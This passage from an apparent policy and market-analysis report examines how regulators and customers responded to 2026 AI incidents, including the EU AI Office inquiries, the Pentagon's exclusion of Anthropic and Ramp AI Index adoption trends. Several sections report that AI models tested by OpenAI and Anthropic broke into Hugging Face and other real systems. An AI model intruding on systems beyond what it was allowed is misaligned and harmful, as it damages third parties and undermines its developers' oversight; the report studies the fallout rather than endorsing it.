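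Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act came closer to covering the July tests, though he too had written his proposal beforehand. He announced it on July 21, shortly before OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to give the NSA access to the most capable models at least 21 days before release, and companies that refused could face fines of at least $100,000 a day. King & Spalding's law firm analysis, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), notes that the government could not block a release or make a company fix what the NSA found. The firm also thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. The bill would apply only when a company was about to release a model, so the NSA would not have seen OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never intended to release.

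### The European inquiries

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, that requires developers of advanced models to assess and reduce the most serious risks. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the first requests without naming the companies. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

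Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. In a formal case, the Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

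The legal difficulty is the same as with the American bill, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened in tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. That argument seems stronger for models the companies also sell, such as Opus 4.7, than for prototypes. If the Commission loses the argument, the law would not cover a break-in by a model during testing, even a week before its release, though it would cover the same model's effects on customers.

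### Whether anyone stopped buying

No government is known to have stopped buying from OpenAI or Anthropic because of the intrusions. The Pentagon was removing Claude that summer, but it was acting on the supply chain designation it had made in March.

Federal agencies continued to expand their use of AI agents. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August GSA was preparing an event where government employees would connect AI systems to public services, using test environments without restricted data. It also reports warnings from former officials and security experts that a similar accident could reach a federal network. They recommended better separation between systems and firm technical limits on what agents can do, which would help with any company's model. Excluding OpenAI would have protected agencies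 only if its competitors tested more safely, and Anthropic's disclosure suggested that at least one of them did not.

### The cases compared

| Case | Reaction time | Severity | Breadth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 | 4 days from release (US Navy), 10 (Italy), 15 (Australia) | Removal from official devices, and a public block in Italy | One company | No end date |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | 1 day (Turkey), no binding US act | GSA dropped a planned deal | One company | 79 days |
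| Grok's images, January 2026 | About a week (Indonesia) | National blocks, but no loss of US business | One company | About 3 weeks |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days from release | Worldwide shutdown | Two models, then informal limits on OpenAI | 18 days |
| Intrusions, July 2026 | Up to 80 days (EU requests), no binding US act | Questions | Two companies | Still open |

The reaction times for DeepSeek and Fable 5 start from the product's release because there was no public incident to count from. The public learned of the Fable flaw from the order itself. The European Commission can fine a company for failing to answer its requests, but it has not yet required either company to change anything.

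### Why the flaw brought a shutdown and the intrusions brought questions

The July intrusions caused harm, while nobody has shown that the Fable flaw harmed anyone. One explanation for the government's different reactions is that officials had a legal power suited to only one of the cases. Export controls apply to products that foreigners can use, such as Fable 5. The OpenAI prototype was not on sale, so Commerce could not have prevented a second accident by restricting who could log in to ChatGPT, and no American law governed how a company tests its own models.

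This explains much but not everything. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, was a commercial product, and an official who wanted to punish OpenAI or force it into talks could have restricted it. The Commerce Department had used export controls in June, even though they were a poor fit then too.

Timing probably mattered too. In June, officials faced a danger that might grow every hour the model stayed online. When OpenAI disclosed the intrusion in July, it was over, the prototype was offline and the company was cooperating with the victim. Officials treated Juniper gently for similar reasons in 2015. OpenAI had also reported its own failure, and Anthropic might not have searched its test runs if officials had responded to that disclosure with a shutdown. OpenAI deserves somewhat less credit for reporting the failure, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

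The administration's bad relations with Anthropic offer another explanation. It had designated the company a supply chain risk three months before the Fable order, and Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. OpenAI, by contrast, had limited GPT-5.6 when the government asked. But if hostility were the only cause, a second order would have been likely in July, when Anthropic admitted that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and none came. By then Anthropic had repaired its relations with the Commerce Department, so a company's willingness to cooperate may explain the government's actions better than dislike of Anthropic.

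Officials may also have learned from the disruption caused by the first order. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, criticized the June order as a "blunt trade instrument" and complained that the government had no option between inaction and a shutdown with worldwide effects. A month after causing such a shutdown, the administration had reason to avoid another, and it lacked the milder tools Lieu wanted.

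His bill would supply those tools for a deployed model with weak safeguards, which is how the bill's sponsors describe Fable 5. Officials would still have to rely on what a company chose to tell them about an accident in its own laboratory. Anthropic's June commitments leave a similar gap. They concern people who misuse its models or get around the safeguards, and do not clearly require the company to report what the models do on their own during a test.

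## How incidents move market share between AI labs

Officials responded to the July intrusions mostly by asking questions, but customers need no legal power to leave a lab. Governments, consumers and businesses reacted differently to the events of 2026. The Pentagon signed a replacement within hours of excluding Anthropic. Consumers flocked to Claude for at least several days. Businesses kept adding Anthropic as a supplier, as they had for months, and neither the exclusion nor the later incidents had a clear effect on whom they paid.

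### The Pentagon's new suppliers

OpenAI announced a deal on February 27 that would effectively replace Anthropic with ChatGPT in classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon could find a replacement within hours because it already had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. xAI had also accepted the term that Anthropic refused. Moving the work took much longer than signing a supplier, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

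After the announcement, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and said it would amend the contract so that the government could not use its systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Anthropic had lost its contract over two restrictions, one of which was similar. If the Pentagon accepted a limit beyond existing law from OpenAI after refusing one from Anthropic, the dispute was probably less about surveillance than about who decides when a limit applies. But if OpenAI's clause only repeated existing law, the Pentagon made no concession.

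Altman also called the exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision" and urged the government to reverse it. Lockheed, by contrast, had sued Boeing before taking over its launches. OpenAI's position makes sense because it now had the same customer and could expect the same treatment if it refused a demand.

The contract was worth little to either lab. Anthropic's agreement came to at most $100 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of its annualized revenue (a recent month's sales scaled up to a year), which Willison, citing the Financial Times, puts at $65 billion in July 2026. The exclusion could do serious damage only if it frightened away other customers.

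### Consumers

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the app analytics company Sensor Tower that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before. Over the four days to March 3, removals ran at three times the previous month's average. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when Claude reached the top of Apple's US store. On Monday, Americans downloaded Claude more than ChatGPT for the first time.

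Judging by the timing, people seem to have come to Claude because of Anthropic's refusal and turned against ChatGPT because of OpenAI's acceptance. Claude's downloads jumped on Friday, the day Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic. ChatGPT's US downloads also rose that day, by 14%, but fell by 13% on Saturday, when most people would have heard about OpenAI's deal. Some of the growth had nothing to do with either company's conduct. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9%, compared with a usual daily rise of about 2%.

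These percentages make the shift look larger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times Claude's. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% on Saturday, but people probably use it less at weekends anyway, and Lee puts the fall from a week earlier at only 2%. Claude was also rising in Apple's store before the dispute peaked. It ranked 124th on January 28 and had climbed roughly a hundred places by February 22, although climbing the last twenty places usually takes far more downloads than climbing the first hundred.

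The figures end on March 3, which is too early to tell whether the newcomers stayed. Claude's subscription revenue through the app rose by 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, which is the best sign that some of them meant to stay, since paying takes more commitment than downloading a free app.

### What the Ramp AI Index measures

Business customers typically bring in more revenue than consumers, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The Ramp AI Index is the best public record of which labs businesses pay. Ramp supplies companies with payment cards and bill-payment software, so it can see which customers paid an AI company in a given month. The index counts a firm that paid Anthropic any amount as an Anthropic customer, and it now covers more than 85,000 American businesses (Ramp, 2026).

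The index counts firms, so a start-up with one subscription counts the same as a bank with a million-dollar contract. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), estimates in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Either lab could therefore lose several of its biggest customers without a visible change in its share.

Ramp's data exclude free tools and employees' personal accounts. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, they also leave out AI features built into other software. This last omission matters here because Claude reached the Pentagon largely through contractors' products.

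Ramp's customers are also unusual. Ramp (2025) accepted as "a fair criticism" that firms choosing its AI-oriented service are more likely to buy AI. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, notes that the data exclude large enterprises that manage their spending through companies such as American Express. Large defense contractors, which have the most reason to drop Claude, may therefore be largely missing. Ramp found that 55.9% of its businesses paid for AI in September 2026. A representative Census Bureau survey put AI use at 19.8% of US businesses in the spring, according to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*. The gap does not mean that either figure is wrong, because paying for AI and using it are different measures and the figures cover different firms.

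The index is better for tracking changes in adoption than for judging how many American firms use Claude, but only while Ramp's method stays the same. In June 2026 Ramp changed it to capture large companies' payments better, and reported a sample of more than 70,000 firms. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) put Anthropic at 41% in May, up 2.5 points, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1. Those changes imply April figures of about 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI under the new method, compared with the 34.4% and 32.3% Ramp originally published. Comparing OpenAI's old April figure with its new May one would therefore suggest a gain of about seven points, when the new method shows a slight fall.

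The change in method also moves the date when Anthropic overtook OpenAI from April to May.

### The index month by month

The table shows the share of Ramp's businesses that paid each lab and the monthly change Ramp reported. Anthropic's November share and OpenAI's February share are calculated from figures Ramp published for neighboring months.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
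| October 2025 | 14.3% (+2.1) | 35.8% (+0.3) | |
| November | 15.1% (+0.8) | 34.8% (−1.0) | |
| December | 16.7% (+1.6) | 36.8% (+2.0) | |
| January 2026 | 19.5% (+2.8) | 35.9% (−0.9) | |
| February | 24.4% (+4.9) | about 35.4% | Exclusion announced on the 27th |
| March | 30.6% (+6.3) | 35.2% | Designations, then an injunction |
| April, old method | 34.4% (+3.8) | 32.3% (−2.9) | |
| April, new method | about 38.5% | about 39.6% | |
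| May | 41.0% (+2.5) | 39.5% (−0.1) | |
| June | 42.4% (+1.4) | 39.5% (−0.1) | Fable 5 shut down for 18 days |
| July | 43.5% (+1.1) | 39.7% (+0.2) | Both labs disclose intrusions |
| August | 43.8% (+0.3) | 39.8% (+0.1) | |
| September | 43.8% (+0.2) | 40.6% (+1.1) | Appeals court upholds exclusion on the 25th |
| October | 44.8% (+1.1) | 40.6% (0.0) | |

Ramp later lowered its August figures to 43.5% and 39.5%, so September shows a gain for Anthropic even though its 43.8% is the same as the August figure first reported. The 0.3-point revision is as large as Anthropic's reported gain for August, so changes of that size mean very little.

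None of the incidents after April shows up clearly in the index. Anthropic gained 1.4 points in June, though its newest models were unavailable for more than half the month. The index detects such gaps poorly because a firm that moved to an older Claude model for 18 days still counted as a customer. Slash, a second card company, recorded more movement. Its *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic "retook the lead" from OpenAI in July, so OpenAI must have led earlier. The shutdown may have helped OpenAI, but Slash publishes only percentages of its own customers' spending.

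Both labs grew more slowly in August, just after they disclosed the intrusions. Buyers may have been reacting to the disclosures, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that new adoption of AI was slowing in general. In September, OpenAI had its largest monthly gain under the new method. Anthropic gained 1.1 points in October, the first full month after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, although lawyers had advised contractors to consider dropping its products.

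xAI's record is similar. In July 2025, the month Grok praised Hitler in public, the share of Ramp's businesses paying xAI rose from 0.6% to 1.5%, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*. By October 2026 it had reached 6.3%, after a gain of 2.2 points in one month.

### An event study of March

March 2026 is the only month that might show a large effect. Anthropic gained 6.3 points that month, its biggest rise up to then. The announcements came on the second-to-last day of February, so almost all of February preceded them. The figures needed, from October to March, all predate Ramp's change of method.

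The estimated effect of the exclusion depends on how one describes the earlier trend.

| Assumption | Predicted share in March | Actual share minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The average gain from October to February (2.4 points) continues | 26.8% | +3.8 |
| February's gain (4.9 points) repeats | 29.3% | +1.3 |
| The share grows by a quarter again, as in February | 30.5% | +0.1 |
| The gain increases by another 2.1 points, as in February | 31.4% | −0.8 |

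Comparing against the average makes the exclusion look most beneficial, but it is the least reliable comparison because Anthropic's growth had been speeding up since November. Estimates that account for this acceleration show almost no effect from the exclusion. There may still have been a small positive effect, since no company can keep accelerating for long and growth might otherwise have slowed in March instead of April. Five earlier months are too few to tell, and I would not read anything into a one-point difference.

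The calculation also shows only the net effect. Some contractors stopped using Claude in March, while other firms may have chosen it because they admired Anthropic's stand, and these gains and losses could have canceled each other out. Firms that joined Ramp during these months could also have raised Anthropic's share without any existing Ramp customer changing what it bought.

After the Pentagon's attack on Anthropic, Kharazian wrote in Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) that businesses had "shrugged it off". The figures fit that claim well, at least for the kind of company that uses Ramp, but they do not support the stronger claim that the attack won Anthropic business customers.

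### Other causes of Anthropic's growth

OpenAI's share slipped by only about 0.2 points in March, which suggests that few customers canceled over its Pentagon deal. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* had already found in January that both labs lost about 4% of their business customers each month, and that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Firms were mostly adding a second supplier. OpenAI's drop of 2.9 points in April could be a delayed boycott, since companies often wait for a subscription to run out before canceling. But Ramp soon decided that its method did not capture large companies' payments well enough, so part of the drop may not have been real.

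Demand for programming tools explains Anthropic's rise better than a political reaction does. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, and Anthropic sells Claude Code, its programming tool, mainly to them. In March, Anthropic led OpenAI by 63% to 54% in the information sector, which includes software, and by 66% to 59% among firms with venture capital. OpenAI still led in most other industries. A political reaction would probably have been spread more evenly across industries, although young technology firms may also have been more sympathetic to Anthropic than most.

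Better models probably helped too. In December 2025, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* argued that the effect of the year's earlier advances had faded and that adoption would need another advance to rise again. Anthropic's growth sped up from that month.

According to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, did the same tasks as Claude for less money, and switching cost very little. Claude also had frequent outages that spring because Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic still gained customers in April, so its advantage must have been considerable. But it was gaining fewer each month, and price and outages explain that more simply than anything officials did.

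### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Few models have had as much publicity as Fable 5 got from the June shutdown, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in its first month back, the model made up 11.4% of businesses' spending with Anthropic and only 6% of the tokens, or units of text, they bought from the company. OpenAI's comparable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 23% of spending with OpenAI and 25% of tokens.

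Fable cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as Sol, and the price alone could explain the difference. *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) also reports customers choosing cheaper alternatives. But the government's intervention may also have reduced Anthropic's sales. Сизов quotes Kharazian blaming both the price and regulators' data retention requirements. Anthropic had told Fable users that it must keep their data for 30 days. This annoyed some of them, as did the new classifier's interruptions.

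By August, OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35% since the start of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion. The Financial Times credited the July launch of GPT-5.6, though GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face that month. Anthropic's revenue rose 38%, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, across the weeks of the Fable shutdown and its own disclosure. Buyers evidently cared far more about the models' capabilities and price than about how they had behaved in a test.

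### What the labs stand to gain or lose

Anthropic's experience shows that a lab can gain customers when the government punishes it, but only under narrow conditions. The government punished Anthropic for refusing to allow uses that many people disliked, and even commentators with no stake in the company, such as Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute, applauded the refusal. A lab that lost a contract for leaking data could not expect such support. The gain was also largest among app users, who could switch in a minute, and was not visible among the firms that provide most of the revenue. The exclusion has no end date, so provoking one would be a poor way to win customers.

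There is no sign that customers penalize a lab for disclosing its own failures. OpenAI's share held steady after July 21 and Anthropic's after July 30. This should reassure labs that are deciding whether to publish, but only partly, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI came forward, and Anthropic followed a rival that had taken the worst of the publicity. A lab that comes forward alone about a failure nobody else has noticed might do worse, as USIS did.

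Regulators are the larger risk. The European Commission is preparing cases against the two labs that reported intrusions, based partly on what they disclosed. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its old test runs, and a competitor that never searched has nothing to disclose. If only labs that disclose incidents are investigated, a cautious lawyer will advise a lab not to search. Officials could reduce this problem by requiring every large lab to search its records and by treating prompt reports leniently, much as debarring officials already consider whether a company reported itself.

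Accusing a rival seems to help the accuser less in AI than it did in rocket launches. Lockheed was Boeing's only rival, and only Boeing was at fault. AI labs tend to share the same weaknesses. Other companies' models could find the same software bugs as Fable 5, and soon after the June order the government asked OpenAI to restrict its new models too. OpenAI's share of Ramp's businesses did not rise that month. A lab that accuses a rival can therefore face tests and restrictions itself without gaining any customers.

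Anthropic made the comparison more quietly in its July report, which contrasted its own incidents favorably with OpenAI's. Customers did not visibly reward Anthropic for this, and OpenAI gained more than Anthropic over the next two months. The government contract is the only clear case of a rival benefiting. OpenAI got it by being available and willing to sign, while publicly defending the company it replaced.

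Buyers can easily switch between labs, so those who stay are not trapped the way agencies are with Microsoft. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic paid both. Such a firm could move its work to the safer lab in a day if it knew which lab was safer. When both labs report the same kind of failure within nine days, the firm has no reason to move between them, and only a third company could gain. xAI's share did not jump until October, and Kharazian attributes the jump to its programming tools and a popular consumer agent.

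In late September, OpenAI canceled a release of its Astra model over security, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. OpenAI's share of token spending then fell, though probably more because of price cuts than worries about security. Among a smaller group of Ramp's customers, its share fell from 44.2% to 35.1% between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, while Anthropic's rose from 51.3% to 60.5%. Over the same weeks, OpenAI's average price fell by 42% and Anthropic's by 16%, and OpenAI's share of the tokens themselves fell by only three points. Over October as a whole, spending on OpenAI's tokens grew slightly faster than spending on Anthropic's.
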